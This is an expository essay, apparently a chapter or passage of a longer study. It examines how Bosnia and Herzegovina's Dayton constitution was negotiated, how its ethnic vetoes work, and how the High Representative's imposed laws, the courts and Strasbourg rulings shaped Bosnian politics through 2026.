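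The three Western powers gave up most of their reserved powers on 5 May 1955, when the occupation ended and the Occupation Statute lapsed under treaties with the West German government. They kept their rights over Berlin, reunification and a final peace settlement. They also kept some emergency rights to protect their troops until West Germany passed its own emergency laws in 1968. In the treaty of September 1990 that cleared the way for reunification, the three powers and the Soviet Union agreed to end their remaining rights over Germany. They suspended those rights on 3 October, the day the country reunited, and the treaty came into force the following March.

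## The drafting record: Bosnia and Herzegovina at Dayton, 1995

Unlike the West German delegates, the leaders who negotiated Bosnia's constitution in November 1995 still had armies in the field, and only a recent ceasefire kept them from fighting. They could reject a draft they disliked, as the warring parties had done several times since 1992.

### The earlier peace plans

The Dayton constitution reused much of the earlier failed plans. Laura Wise, in the British Academy's *Case Study / Bosnia-Herzegovina*, traces the ethnic division of the state to the Carrington-Cutileiro plan of March 1992, shortly before the war. The plan proposed a state of three units "based on national principles". All three sides accepted it at first, but the Bosnian presidency later rejected it.

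The Vance-Owen plan of 1993 would have given each people three seats in a nine-member presidency and a veto on matters of vital concern. These arrangements were meant to last only until the parties negotiated a new constitution. The Bosnian Serb leaders signed on condition that their assembly approve the plan, but the assembly rejected it. A third plan, in July 1993, would have turned Bosnia into a union of three republics.

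In early 1994, the American-brokered Washington Agreement ended a separate war between Bosniaks and Croats and joined their territory in the Federation, which had its own constitution and was divided into cantons. That summer, the Contact Group (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany) proposed giving the Federation 51 per cent of Bosnia and the Serbs 49 per cent.

Bosnia's shared presidency had a Yugoslav precedent. Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution provided for a collective presidency of eight members, one for each republic and autonomous province. James O'Brien, an American lawyer who took part in the Dayton talks, writes in *The Dayton Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina* that this system was "wired to produce confusion and deadlock". He says the parties drew on their Yugoslav experience and agreed from the start that several people should share Bosnia's presidency.

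### What the parties settled in September

Peter Galbraith, then the American ambassador to Croatia, recalls that the parties had agreed on much of the settlement before they reached Dayton (Galbraith 2025, in *The Road to Dayton*). On 8 September 1995 the foreign ministers of Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia met in Geneva and accepted a one-page statement (*Agreed Basic Principles*, 1995, in the peace-agreement database PA-X). Bosnia would remain one state within its existing borders but consist of two Entities, with the territory divided 51 to 49. Each Entity would keep its constitution, with amendments, and could form "parallel special relationships" with neighbouring countries. The Entities would settle disputes between them by arbitration.

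In New York on 26 September, the same three ministers agreed to a second statement, which the Office of the High Representative (OHR) publishes as *Further Agreed Basic Principles* (1995). It provided for a parliament, a presidency, a cabinet and a constitutional court. A parliamentary majority would have to include at least a third of the votes from each Entity. A minority that dissented from a presidency decision could appeal to its Entity's parliament, which could cancel the decision by a two-thirds vote.

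The vetoes in the New York statement belonged mainly to the two Entities. At Dayton the parties added a second chamber in which each of the three peoples had a veto. They also changed who would hear an objection from a member of the presidency. Under the New York rule, a Croat member's objection would have gone to the Federation's whole parliament, where the Croats would have needed Bosniak votes. Under the final text, it goes only to the Croat delegates in the Federation's upper house. *A Constitution of the People and How to Achieve It* reports that the State Department apparently tried to reopen the question of vetoes at Dayton, without success.

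### Who wrote the text and who negotiated it

American officials outlined a peace agreement in late August and had drafted the core of a constitution by the end of the first week of October. European experts presented proposals in the last week before the conference, and officials in Washington merged these with the American draft, mostly over the final weekend. O'Brien says that international lawyers drafted every part of the agreement and that the Contact Group's senior representatives approved it before the parties saw it.

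The American diplomat Rudolph Perina remembers the Europeans as largely symbolic guests at "a U.S. show" (Perina (2025), in *Dayton Accords, U.S. Product, and Milosevic's Urge to End the War*). O'Brien gives them more credit but agrees that the Americans prepared most of the papers and decided when to present them. The Europeans argued for a strong government under a prime minister. The Serb delegation objected to any central body called a government, so the constitution has a "Council of Ministers" with a "chair".

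The delegations mostly stayed apart, so no party knew how the others had reacted to its proposals, or even whether the mediators had passed them on. Senior negotiators met face to face once early on, and the meeting produced extreme demands and recriminations. The delegations paid little attention to the constitution for two weeks, then negotiated most of the governing arrangements between 14 and 21 November.

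Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, represented the Bosnian Serbs at Dayton because the Americans refused to negotiate with the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadzic and Ratko Mladic, whom the war-crimes tribunal in The Hague had indicted. Croatia's government represented the Bosnian Croats. Both groups had their own delegates at the talks, but Milosevic and the Croatian government could have them excluded from any session. Neither group's leader initialled the agreement.

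Ordinary Bosnians had even less part in the drafting. The talks took place under a news blackout, and the constitution took effect on signature, without a referendum or a debate in any elected assembly. The mediators chose this method because parties had escaped earlier plans by saying they needed approval at home, as the Bosnian Serbs had done in 1993. In Elster's terms, the mediators removed the downstream constraint. According to O'Brien, both Entity legislatures later approved the text, but the mediators had warned the parties not to come back without that approval.

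The preamble nevertheless declares that Bosniaks, Croats, Serbs and the country's citizens "hereby determine" the constitution. Roma, Jews, displaced people and women's groups had almost no access to the talks. Wise counts 113 peace agreements concerning Bosnia in the PA-X database and finds that none was signed explicitly on behalf of women's groups. Bosnia has no official translation of its constitution. FAMA Collection's *General Framework Agreement for Peace in Bosnia and Herzegovina* explains that Croatia and Serbia sent draft translations to France for experts to finalise, but Bosnia never sent one.

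### What Annex 4 set up

The *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, available in full from OHR, gives the central institutions ten responsibilities, including foreign policy, foreign trade, customs, monetary policy, immigration and air traffic control. Everything it does not expressly assign to them belongs to the Entities. In 1995 that meant the police, schools, most courts and the armies. The central institutions also depend on the Entities for money, since the Federation must supply two-thirds of their budget and Republika Srpska one-third, apart from any revenue parliament raises in other ways.

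The central institutions can take on more powers if the Entities agree, or if this is necessary to preserve Bosnia's sovereignty and territorial integrity. O'Brien says the drafters deliberately left room for the central institutions to grow. They often gave the centre authority over "policy", as in "customs policy", without settling who would carry it out. The Serbs and Croats could read such a clause narrowly and the Bosniaks broadly, so all of them could accept it.

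Voters in the Federation elect the Bosniak and Croat members of the Presidency, and voters in Republika Srpska elect the Serb member. The three are supposed to seek consensus, but two can outvote the third. The dissenting member then has three days to declare the decision "destructive of a vital interest" of his Entity. A Serb member refers it to Republika Srpska's National Assembly, and a Bosniak or Croat member refers it to his own people's delegates in the Federation's upper house. If two-thirds of the assembly or those delegates support him within ten days, the decision has no effect.

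Parliament has two chambers. The House of Representatives has 42 members, 28 from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. The House of Peoples has five Bosniaks and five Croats from the Federation and five Serbs from Republika Srpska, all chosen by the Entities' legislators. The law professor Fred Morrison mistakenly wrote in *The Constitution of Bosnia-Herzegovina* (1996) that the lower house also reserves a third of its seats for each people. Its seats and blocking votes are based on Entity, so a Serb from Sarajevo can sit there for the Federation.

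The Constitutional Court has nine judges. The Federation's lower house chooses four, Republika Srpska's assembly chooses two, and the president of the European Court of Human Rights chooses three after consulting the Presidency. These three may not be citizens of Bosnia or of any neighbouring country. They need the votes of only two Bosnian judges to form a majority, which helps explain why Bosnian politicians still argue over their seats. After five years, parliament could change by law how these three are chosen.

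Foreigners also held deciding votes elsewhere. The International Monetary Fund appointed the central bank's first governor, who could break ties on the bank's board, and eight of the fourteen members of a separate human-rights chamber came from abroad. Morrison saw the number of such posts as a measure of how little the parties trusted one another.

### How a bill can fail

Suppose a member introduces a bill to create a single customs service. All 28 Federation members and four of the 14 from Republika Srpska vote for it, and the other ten vote against, so it has a majority of 32 to 10. But the four votes are less than a third of those from Republika Srpska, so the chair and two deputy chairs, one from each people, have three days to find a compromise. If they fail, the bill is defeated, because the ten opponents are more than two-thirds of their Entity's members, even though they are less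 than a quarter of the house.

If one of the ten changes sides, the bill passes by 33 to 9 and goes to the House of Peoples, which needs a quorum of nine delegates, including at least three from each people. If three of the five Croats stay away, the chamber cannot vote, even if the other 12 delegates are present.

If the three Croats do attend, they are a majority of the Croat delegates and can declare the bill destructive of a vital interest of the Croat people. The constitution does not define a vital interest. The bill then needs separate majorities among the Bosniaks, the Croats and the Serbs, so the same three can defeat it even if the other 12 delegates vote for it. If most of the Bosniak or Serb delegates dispute the declaration, a commission with one delegate from each people has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the matter goes to the Constitutional Court, which reviews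 it for "procedural regularity". Morrison takes this to mean that the judges may check whether the Croats followed the procedure but not whether the interest is vital.

These are the ways to stop a bill when every member who attends also votes:

| Chamber | Method | Votes or absences needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House of Representatives | Ordinary defeat | 21 of 42 against |
| House of Representatives | Entity vote | 10 of 14 from Republika Srpska, or 19 of 28 from the Federation, against |
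| House of Peoples | No quorum | 3 of any people's 5 delegates absent |
| House of Peoples | Ordinary defeat | 8 of 15 against |
| House of Peoples | Entity vote | 4 of 5 from Republika Srpska, or 7 of 10 from the Federation, against |
| House of Peoples | Vital-interest veto | 3 of any people's 5 delegates |

Three delegates are therefore enough to block almost anything. The politicians who control the Entities' legislatures, rather than the voters, choose these delegates. Their power to block protects the Croats, the smallest of the three peoples, from a permanent majority of the other two. But it also favours parties that want strong Entities. If a bill to strengthen the centre fails, the power stays with the Entities, so these parties can usually get their way by blocking, while a party that wants a stronger state has to win every vote. Budgets are a partial exception, because the previous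 year's budget continues provisionally if parliament cannot agree on a new one.

Constitutional amendments are harder still to pass because, on top of the ordinary requirements, they need a two-thirds majority of those voting in the House of Representatives. If everyone votes, two-thirds is 28, the same as the number of Federation members. But even if all 28 voted together, Republika Srpska's members or the Serb delegates in the upper house could block the change. No amendment may reduce the rights in Article II of the constitution. As of 2021, parliament had amended the constitution only once, in 2009, to recognise the self-governing district of Brčko (Eurasia Review's *Constitutional Reform In Contemporary Bosnia*).

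### What the wartime leaders wanted and got

Bosniak leaders wanted a single state that no region could leave, with a strong central government in which they expected to have a majority. They got the single state but not the strong government. Croat leaders wanted to be equal partners despite their smaller numbers, and they got equal standing in the House of Peoples and the Presidency. Serb leaders wanted to run Republika Srpska with little interference, and for the most part they could, but they did not get a right to secede.

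The negotiators also pursued their own interests. O'Brien describes delegates who picked out the jobs they wanted and tried to shape those offices to suit themselves. In the last days of the talks, the parties insisted on adding the House of Peoples, whose membership their own organisations would control.

The rules for electing the Presidency show party interest most clearly. Representatives of the three delegations met to discuss them, in one of the few sessions where Bosnian Serbs spoke for themselves. The Serbs expected to keep control of Republika Srpska, so they were content to let only its voters choose the Serb member. The Croat leaders had little interest in letting Croats in Republika Srpska vote for the Croat member, because they thought these voters would be less nationalistic than those in the leaders' own strongholds. The parties had been enemies in the war, but each gained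 from excluding the same kinds of voters and candidates.

This arrangement is in tension with another part of the peace agreement, which gave refugees the right to go home. A Bosniak who returned to Republika Srpska could not stand for the Presidency from there, and neither could a Serb who returned to the Federation. Someone who belonged to none of the three peoples could not stand anywhere, and the European Court of Human Rights later issued judgments against Bosnia over this exclusion.

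### What the mediators changed

The mediators refused some demands, including the parties' proposal that the largest party of each people choose its member of the Presidency. This would have given the nationalist parties permanent control of the office, and the mediators considered it incompatible with an agreement that claimed to create a democracy. Voters elect the members directly instead. O'Brien notes that the parties did not make their boldest proposals in front of their own international advisers, apparently because they knew how the advisers would react.

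Human rights were easier to agree on. Annex 4 makes the European Convention on Human Rights directly applicable in Bosnia, with priority over all other law. Szasz (1995), in *Protecting Human and Minority Rights in Bosnia*, writes that the parties readily accepted such clauses in successive plans because they would have looked bad opposing them and because they wanted protection for their own people in territory that another group controlled.

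The parties were less willing to accept anyone with the power to enforce those rights. O'Brien counts the Constitutional Court among the mediators' main achievements. He says the September principles provided for arbitration instead of a judiciary, and that the mediators could add a court only once their leverage had grown. This is true of the Geneva statement, but the New York statement already included a constitutional court with authority over all constitutional questions. The mediators therefore gained less at Dayton than he suggests. The final text added the three foreign judges and appeals from other courts in Bosnia.

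O'Brien explains that the Bosnian Serbs could not stop these additions because Milosevic wanted to end the economic sanctions on Yugoslavia and would not risk the whole agreement to preserve Republika Srpska's control over its own courts. The mediators could therefore get more from him than from the Bosnian Serb leaders, at least on points he did not care about.

Elsewhere the mediators accepted provisions that served the local parties' own interests. They had no stake in which Bosnian party ruled, so they lost little by accepting rules that entrenched all three. They could look for a compromise when the parties disagreed, but when the parties agreed at the expense of unrepresented voters, nobody at the table had much reason to object. The mediators did so mainly when the result would have been embarrassing. O'Brien himself concluded that "the constitution was the price tag" for an agreement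 that bought off the wartime leaders.

### What the mediators wanted

The mediators had their own interests. O'Brien writes that they were tired of the strain the war had put on relations between America and Europe, and wanted the war off the front pages. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Dayton restored confidence in American leadership, helped give NATO a new role and left President Clinton more sure of himself. Muhamed Sacirbey, Bosnia's foreign minister, resigned during the talks in protest at the pressure on the Bosniaks. He later said that Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, wanted a deal partly out of political ambition and a desire for personal recognition.

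None of these benefits required a particular clause in the constitution. The Americans did not write a military base into it, as they were able to do elsewhere, or favour a Bosnian party as the British had favoured the SPD. Their need for speed shaped the text more. The United States sent 20,000 of NATO's 60,000 troops, and the governments involved promised the military operation would last only a year. O'Brien thinks a temporary foreign administration could not have restrained the wartime factions without soldiers behind it. The mediators therefore had to settle the country's permanent institutions in three weeks, while their leverage was greatest.

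He calls the one-year pledge a mistake, and there were others. The mediators gave the World Bank and other specialist agencies very little part in the talks, and the parties were still renegotiating the central bank in 1997. *A Constitution of the People and How to Achieve It* reports that the State Department also seems to have accepted Milosevic's assurance that Karadzic would lose any postwar election. Karadzic instead kept the title of president of Republika Srpska until July 1996, although the constitution barred the tribunal's fugitives from public office.

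### Whether better terms were possible

Defenders of Dayton say that the parties would not have accepted peace without these terms. In an oral-history collection by ADST, an American association for diplomatic studies, the retired UN official Jacques Paul Klein mentions the common description of Dayton as a bad peace that ended a worse war, and adds that ending the war saved countless thousands of lives. At a 2006 seminar summarised in the Wilson Center's *Constitution Drafting in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, Robert Hayden argued that the parties had gone to war over whether Bosnia should be a state of citizens or of self-governing peoples. At least one of the three parties would always reject a centralised state, so the mediators could not simply have written one.

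The record of earlier plans supports him. Every major plan since 1992 would have shared power among the three peoples, and the parties still rejected them all. In 2005–06, ten years after the war, Bosnian leaders negotiated a set of amendments that fell two votes short in parliament. A few Croat members thought the amendments went too far, and one Bosniak party thought they did not go far enough.

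Williams and Beta (2025), in *Negotiating Peace Under Fire*, reply that the compromises "were not neutral" because they froze the war's territorial divisions and entrenched ethnic power-sharing. Williams and Ramelli (2026), in *Crafting Peace Under Duress*, go further, arguing that Bosnia's present crisis, marked by defiance of state institutions and talk of secession, is the predictable result of a constitution "designed to end a war, not to sustain durable democratic governance". They blame the pressures of wartime negotiation, which put military enforcement ahead of constitutional design, and the vetoes, which they trace to an undemocratic Yugoslav model. Paul Williams was a legal adviser to the Bosnian delegation at Dayton, which had wanted a stronger state, so his account comes from one of the negotiating parties, much as O'Brien's comes from the mediators.

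Morrison worried in 1996 about the example Dayton set for other wars, because it suggested that "ethnic separatists can get most of what they want". The online magazine Responsible Statecraft calls the outcome "de facto partition" and notes that the Clinton administration had refused to make such concessions to the Serbs before 1995. But Hronesova (2015) thinks it unfair to blame Dayton for everything that has gone wrong since, because patronage, corruption and politicians' unwillingness to reform have also caused many of the problems.

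Holbrooke kept to the 51:49 territorial split because he feared that a different one would set the Croats against the Serbs, drive out more refugees and leave a Serb entity too weak to survive. He later thought it might have been a mistake not to bargain harder over the split, not to bomb the Bosnian Serb forces for longer, and to accept the name Republika Srpska. The Serbs were losing ground at the time of the negotiations, so he may well have been able to get more. But he could not know how much more fighting it would have taken, and Bosnians would have suffered most of the casualties.

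The defence is convincing that some form of veto was needed, since no party would have disarmed and trusted the others to use a majority fairly. It is weaker on why these particular vetoes had to be permanent. The Vance-Owen plan had offered temporary ones, and the New York statement had no separate chamber for the three peoples. Before Dayton the negotiators discussed an interim arrangement, a short set of governing principles, and an extension of the Federation to cover the whole country. O'Brien says they considered none of these ideas at length. The parties wanted to lock in their gains and the mediators wanted a final settlement, so nobody found out whether the parties would have accepted vetoes that expired.

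## Bosnia since 1995: the international supervisor and the courts

The Dayton mediators let three delegates in the upper house block almost any law. They gave the High Representative no obvious way to get a blocked law passed, but two years later he was imposing laws himself.

### How a coordinator became a lawmaker

The post of High Representative comes from the peace agreement's tenth annex. In OHR's *Annex 10*, Bosnia, Croatia, Yugoslavia and the two Entities ask for an official to "facilitate the Parties' own efforts" and coordinate the civilian agencies. He is to monitor, report, stay in contact with the parties and help resolve difficulties as he judges necessary. Article V makes him "the final authority in theater" on interpreting the agreement on civilian implementation.

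For two years the High Representatives could only persuade. Ashdown recalled in *Speech by the High Representative, Paddy Ashdown, to the Venice Commission* (2004) that his predecessors spent that time in "sterile negotiation" with many of the people who had caused the war, while militants frightened refugees away from their homes.

In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council met in Bonn. Pepic (2025) describes the Council as an informal group of 55 states and organisations that the Dayton agreement never mentions. According to OHR's *PIC Bonn Conclusions*, the Council welcomed the "intention" of Carlos Westendorp, then High Representative, to use his authority over interpretation to make binding decisions. He could decide when and where meetings were held and who chaired them, and take interim measures when the parties failed to agree. He could also act against officials who broke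 their commitments under the peace agreement or missed meetings without good cause. Interim measures would stay in force until the Presidency or the Council of Ministers adopted its own decision consistent with the peace agreement.

The Council therefore approved Westendorp's reading of a power he already had, and did not claim to give him a new one. Later accounts put it more strongly. The OHR writes on its *Mandate* page that the Council requested him to remove officials and impose laws, although the Bonn passage on his powers does not mention laws.

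Critics object that authority to interpret an agreement does not include authority to add to it. Banning (2015), in *The 'Bonn Powers' of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, calls the powers a "legal figment". The BiH Dayton Project's advocacy paper *The Illegality of the Bonn Powers* (2022) argues that the parties agreed only to a coordinator and facilitator. Ashdown replied that the UN Security Council had reaffirmed the powers in resolutions binding on member states under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. But an article in New Eastern Europe (2025) argues that those resolutions expressed political support and delegated no legal authority.

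Charles Crawford, a former British ambassador in Sarajevo, thought the Bonn powers had no real legal basis and were a "bluff" that worked for many years (Crawford (2011), in *Bosnia the Bonn Powers crawl away to die*). The critics seem to have the better reading of the 1995 text. But Bosnian officials and courts applied the decisions for years, and declaring them all void now would unsettle much of Bosnian law.

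### What the High Representatives imposed

The first imposed law, on citizenship, came within a week of the Bonn conference. The conference had given the parties until 15 December to adopt one, according to Hina, the Croatian news agency. Westendorp imposed it on the 16th, as Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism* records. The parties also had until the end of January to agree on common number plates. The old plates showed which side a driver came from, and many people were afraid to cross between the Entities. Ordinary drivers gained a good deal from the change, and it is hard to see what any foreign government stood to gain. In the spring of 1998 Westendorp imposed the design of the banknotes and rules on flying the state flag (OHR's *Decisions of the High Representative*).

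Peace Accords Matrix counts 29 decisions by the High Representative in 1998 and 90 in 1999. The 1999 decisions covered dismissals, property laws and the return of refugees. Some were very detailed, such as one in December 1999 that gave people four more months to claim socially owned apartments in Republika Srpska (OHR's *HR's Decisions*). Ashdown, who counted only laws and amendments to laws, gave 69 for 2002, including 35 he had inherited from his predecessor, then 42 for 2003 and three for 2004 up to early October. Decisions of every kind totalled nearly 900 by January 2010, according to Bart Szewczyk's paper for the European Union Institute for Security Studies.

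Ante Jelavić was one of the most senior politicians to be dismissed. He was the Croat member of the Presidency and led the HDZ, the main Croat party. In the autumn of 2000 the international officials who ran Bosnia's elections changed how cantonal assemblies chose delegates to the Federation's upper house, so that Bosniak legislators could help pick the Croat delegates. The HDZ responded by declaring a Croat "self-government" in March 2001. Wolfgang Petritsch, the High Representative, dismissed Jelavić on 7 March and barred him from public office. The Office of the High Representative announced the end of the ban in August 2014.

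Petritsch had a strong case against Jelavić, since helping to run a rival government was hardly compatible with serving in the state's Presidency. But the dispute began when foreigners changed an election rule a few weeks before the vote, and the ban on Jelavić lasted thirteen years without any court hearing his side.

### Who can overrule the High Representative

The High Representative takes political guidance from the Peace Implementation Council's Steering Board. Its members are the United States, Russia, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Canada, Japan, the European Union and Turkey, which represents the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (*V BiH imenovali začasnega visokega predstavnika*). He also reports regularly to the Security Council. Bosnian voters have no say in his appointment, and their parliament cannot remove him.

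Bosnia's Constitutional Court has won some control over the laws the High Representative imposes. In January 2000 Wolfgang Petritsch, who then held the office, imposed a law creating a State Border Service after parliament failed to pass it. Members of parliament challenged the law in case U 9/00. The court reasoned that the High Representative had a double role, which it called "functional duality". His authority came from international law, but when he legislated he was standing in for the Bosnian parliament. The result was therefore an ordinary Bosnian law that the court could review, and the court upheld it.

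Dismissals are different, because no Bosnian institution could have made the decision in the High Representative's place. Ashdown told the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, that no court in Bosnia could review them. In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled on an appeal by two dismissed officials, Milorad Bilbija and Dragan Kalinić. It found that Bosnia had violated their rights by giving them no effective remedy, but it did not reinstate them. The European Stability Initiative's *Legal Dynamite* pointed out that Bosnian politicians could now cite their own court to justify disregarding the High Representative's decisions. In March 2007 his office ordered that no Bosnian body could hear challenges to his decisions unless he agreed.

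In October 2007, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled in *Berić and Others* that it could not review the High Representative's dismissals of officials, because he was exercising powers of the Security Council, over which the Court had no jurisdiction. This left dismissed officials with no court to turn to, even though Bosnia's constitution gives the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law.

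### Dependence and obstruction

The main political argument against the High Representative's powers is that they make it rational for local leaders to refuse compromises. A bill might help the country but cost a party leader votes among his own people. His rivals will call him a traitor if he supports it, whereas if he refuses, the High Representative imposes it and he gets the benefits of the law while campaigning against it. So even a leader who privately wants the bill does better by refusing. This is a version of the "culture of acquiescence" that Elkins and colleagues expect wherever a foreign guarantor stays on.

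Ashdown accepted part of this argument, conceding that each dismissal reduced the incentive to build the courts and parliamentary controls that would have made it unnecessary. Crawford thought it had only weakened local responsibility to remove politicians whose elections foreign governments had called free and fair. Chandler (2006) went further in *State-Building in Bosnia*, blaming the international administration, rather than Dayton's many layers of government, for holding the country back.

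Defenders of the Bonn powers reply that domestic institutions were already blocked before those powers existed. In 1996 and 1997, when no foreigner was making difficult decisions for them, Bosnian leaders still failed to agree on a flag, a currency or a citizenship law. Ashdown also pointed to reforms he had not imposed. Commissions with foreign chairs and Bosnian members negotiated changes to taxation, defence and intelligence that strengthened the central state, and the Entities consented to the transfer of powers. He called their consent free, although as High Representative he could dismiss the officials who gave it.

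Events after 2004 provide a rough test of the two views. Ashdown had stopped imposing laws that the European Union required for membership talks, and from 2006 European governments aimed to close the office. If dependence had been the main obstacle, Bosnian politicians should have started to cooperate as the foreigners stepped back, but Szewczyk found deadlock on every substantive issue by early 2010. This counts against the simplest form of the dependence argument, although the office never closed, so leaders could still expect it to step in. Szewczyk recommended keeping the office's powers, but only to preserve peace, promote the democratic process and protect human rights, and with a formal hearing before each decision.

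### The Constitutional Court on the constituent peoples

In 1998 Alija Izetbegović, the Bosniak member of the Presidency, asked the Constitutional Court to review the constitutions of the two Entities. Republika Srpska's constitution described the Entity as a state of the Serb people, and the Federation's named only Bosniaks and Croats as constituent peoples. In July 2000 the court held in case U 5/98 that all three peoples were constituent throughout Bosnia, so neither Entity could reserve that status for some of them. The ruling mattered most to refugees who had returned to an Entity that another people controlled.

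The judges split five to four, with the two Bosniak and three foreign judges in the majority and the two Serb and two Croat judges dissenting. Without the foreign judges, Izetbegović would have lost. The ruling protected people whom wartime leaders had driven out, but it also suited Bosniak parties, which had always wanted a more unified state. The ruling is one reason Serb politicians have never regarded the foreign judges as neutral.

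The Entities did not complete the changes themselves. In April 2002, after months of negotiation between the parties, Petritsch amended both Entity constitutions by decree. Both constitutions now guarantee all three peoples a share of ministerial posts and representation in a second chamber or council, which extends Dayton's ethnic quotas to another level of government.

The court was less willing to judge the constitution itself. In 2006 it refused to test the rules for electing the Presidency against the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges reasoned that the Convention applied in Bosnia because the constitution incorporated it, so it could not override the constitution. Anyone who wanted to challenge the text had to go to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

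### The exclusions before the European Court

Six cases reached judgment in Strasbourg on who could stand or vote for the two most ethnically divided institutions:

| Case | Applicant | Complaint | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sejdić and Finci, 2009 | Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish | Could not stand for the Presidency or the House of Peoples | Violation |
| Zornić, 2014 | Azra Zornić, who declares herself only a citizen of Bosnia | Could not stand for either | Violation |
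| Šlaku, 2016 | Samir Šlaku, who belongs to the Albanian minority | Could not stand for either | Violation |
| Pilav, 2016 | Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska | Could not stand for the Presidency | Violation |
| Pudarić, 2020 | Svetozar Pudarić, a Serb living in the Federation | Could not stand for the Presidency | Violation |
| Kovačević, 2023 and 2025 | Slaven Kovačević, a voter in Sarajevo | Could not vote for the candidates he preferred | Violation, then inadmissible |

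In *Sejdić and Finci* the court accepted that the exclusions had served a purpose in 1995. The war had been so brutal that peace needed the three peoples' approval, which could explain why other communities were not represented at the talks. But by 2009 Bosnia had joined the Council of Europe and promised to review its election laws. The judges also thought the three peoples could share power without shutting everyone else out completely. Giovanni Bonello, the Maltese judge, dissented. He doubted that the danger had passed and did not think a court should upset the balance that had ended the war.

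Šlaku's case was much like the first, but Zornić's and Pilav's widened the principle. Zornić could have stood for election if she had declared herself a Bosniak, Croat or Serb, and the court held that she should not have to. Pilav belonged to a constituent people, but as a Bosniak living in Republika Srpska he could not stand unless he moved to the Federation. Pudarić, a Serb living in the Federation, would have had to move to Republika Srpska.

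Kovačević's complaint was more ambitious because he brought it as a voter. As a resident of the Federation he could vote only for a Bosniak or Croat member of the Presidency, and the House of Peoples had no one to represent citizens outside the three peoples. In August 2023 a Chamber of seven judges ruled by six to one that this was discrimination. It held that any ethnic representation should be secondary to political representation. The Bosnian government's representatives asked for a rehearing, and in June 2025 the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber declared the case inadmissible because Kovačević had not shown that the rules affected him directly enough to make him a victim. The earlier judgments in favour of excluded candidates still stand, so Bosnia must open both institutions to them, but it no longer has to redesign the whole system to comply with a ruling.

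Bosnia has not carried out any of the five binding judgments. In the October 2026 elections, a Roma or Jewish citizen still could not stand for the Presidency. The parties that would have to amend the constitution hold offices that the exclusions protect, and Croat parties have also demanded a change in how voters choose the Croat member. Željko Komšić won that seat four times, largely with votes from mainly Bosniak areas, and the HDZ wanted to prevent a repeat.

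The High Representatives could have tried to impose the change, but Ashdown said that he and his predecessors had always left the state constitution to Bosnia's parliament. Removing the exclusions, which outsiders helped to write, is therefore up to the politicians who benefit from them.

### Election night, October 2022

Christian Schmidt, a former German minister who became High Representative in 2021, was willing to rewrite an Entity's constitution. In 2016 the Constitutional Court had ruled it unconstitutional to guarantee every canton at least one delegate from each people in the Federation's upper house, even where very few of that people lived. Parliament never agreed on a replacement. The HDZ used the dispute to hold up a new Federation government after the 2018 elections, and ministers who had taken office in 2015 were still in office in 2022.

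Schmidt imposed his own solution on 2 October 2022, shortly after the polls closed in a general election. He enlarged the upper house from 58 members to 80, giving each of the three peoples 23 delegates instead of 17 and everyone else 11 instead of seven. He shifted Croat seats towards the cantons where more Croats live, which generally helped the HDZ. He also set deadlines and new voting thresholds to make it harder for one party to stop a government from forming.

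Schmidt argued that he had not affected the votes people cast that day, because the cantonal assemblies choose the delegates afterwards. But voters had just elected those assemblies without knowing how many delegates each would send. The American and British embassies supported him, while the European Union's delegation stressed that the decision was his alone. The new rules did not produce a government, and in April 2023 Schmidt intervened again so that one could be appointed despite a Bosniak vice-president's refusal to approve it.

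In 2000 foreign officials changed how the same chamber chose its Croat delegates, which hurt the HDZ, and in 2022 another foreign official changed the method in the party's favour. None of these officials was competing for a seat, but they still had to decide which local party's complaint to satisfy.

### Dodik's defiance

Schmidt's longest conflict was with Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska. In June 2023 the Entity's assembly voted to stop applying the Constitutional Court's rulings and to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions. Schmidt annulled the legislation on 1 July and made it a crime to disobey his decisions, but Dodik signed the legislation anyway.

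In February 2025 the state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. The assembly retaliated with laws that barred the state's police, prosecutors and judges from working in the Entity, but the Constitutional Court struck down the laws. An appeals panel upheld Dodik's sentence in August. He paid a fine instead of going to prison, and the election commission ended his presidency. In October the assembly withdrew the laws, and the United States lifted its sanctions on him. His party's candidate, Siniša Karan, won the early presidential election in November.

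Schmidt himself had written the offence Dodik was charged with, and it protected Schmidt's own authority, so Dodik could present the case as a foreigner's punishment for disobedience. But Bosnian prosecutors brought the case, Bosnian judges decided it, and Republika Srpska backed down without anyone using force.

### The governments behind the office fall out

Schmidt announced his resignation on 11 May 2026, blaming "huge and unexpected" pressure from Washington (AFP report in BSS, *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy*, 2026). The United States wanted to keep the post, but only with a High Representative who would hand power over to Bosnian institutions. Katić, however, reported in *Diplomatska ofanziva Evrope u BiH uoči izbora visokog predstavnika* that the European affairs ministers of France, Germany and Britain were in Sarajevo on 2 June to support keeping the office's full role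 and the Bonn powers. Russia wanted the office to close at once.

The United States backed an Italian diplomat, Antonio Zanardi Landi, to succeed Schmidt, and most European governments backed René Troccaz of France. According to *Upravni odbor PIC-a i dalje bez odluke o novom visokom predstavniku* (Mavrak, 2026), the Europeans believed that Troccaz would better represent the European Union's interests in Bosnia. They may have thought these were also Bosnia's interests, since its leaders say they want to join the Union. But representing the Union's interests is an unusual qualification for an official whose authority rests on being an impartial guardian of the peace agreement.

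On 30 June the Steering Board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative from 1 July. European Western Balkans' *Louis J. Crishock appointed as the Acting High Representative for BiH* (2026) reports that the Board told him to preserve earlier decisions and act against anyone who tried to undermine them. The Board promised to choose a permanent successor by 14 July, but that day it failed again and extended his appointment until its members could agree (Oslobođenje, *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a*, 2026). Milojević's *Privremeni šef OHR-a kao simbol dubljih podjela Zapada o BiH* notes that the Dayton agreement does not provide for an acting High Representative. Crishock's appointment therefore gave the office's critics another legal argument.

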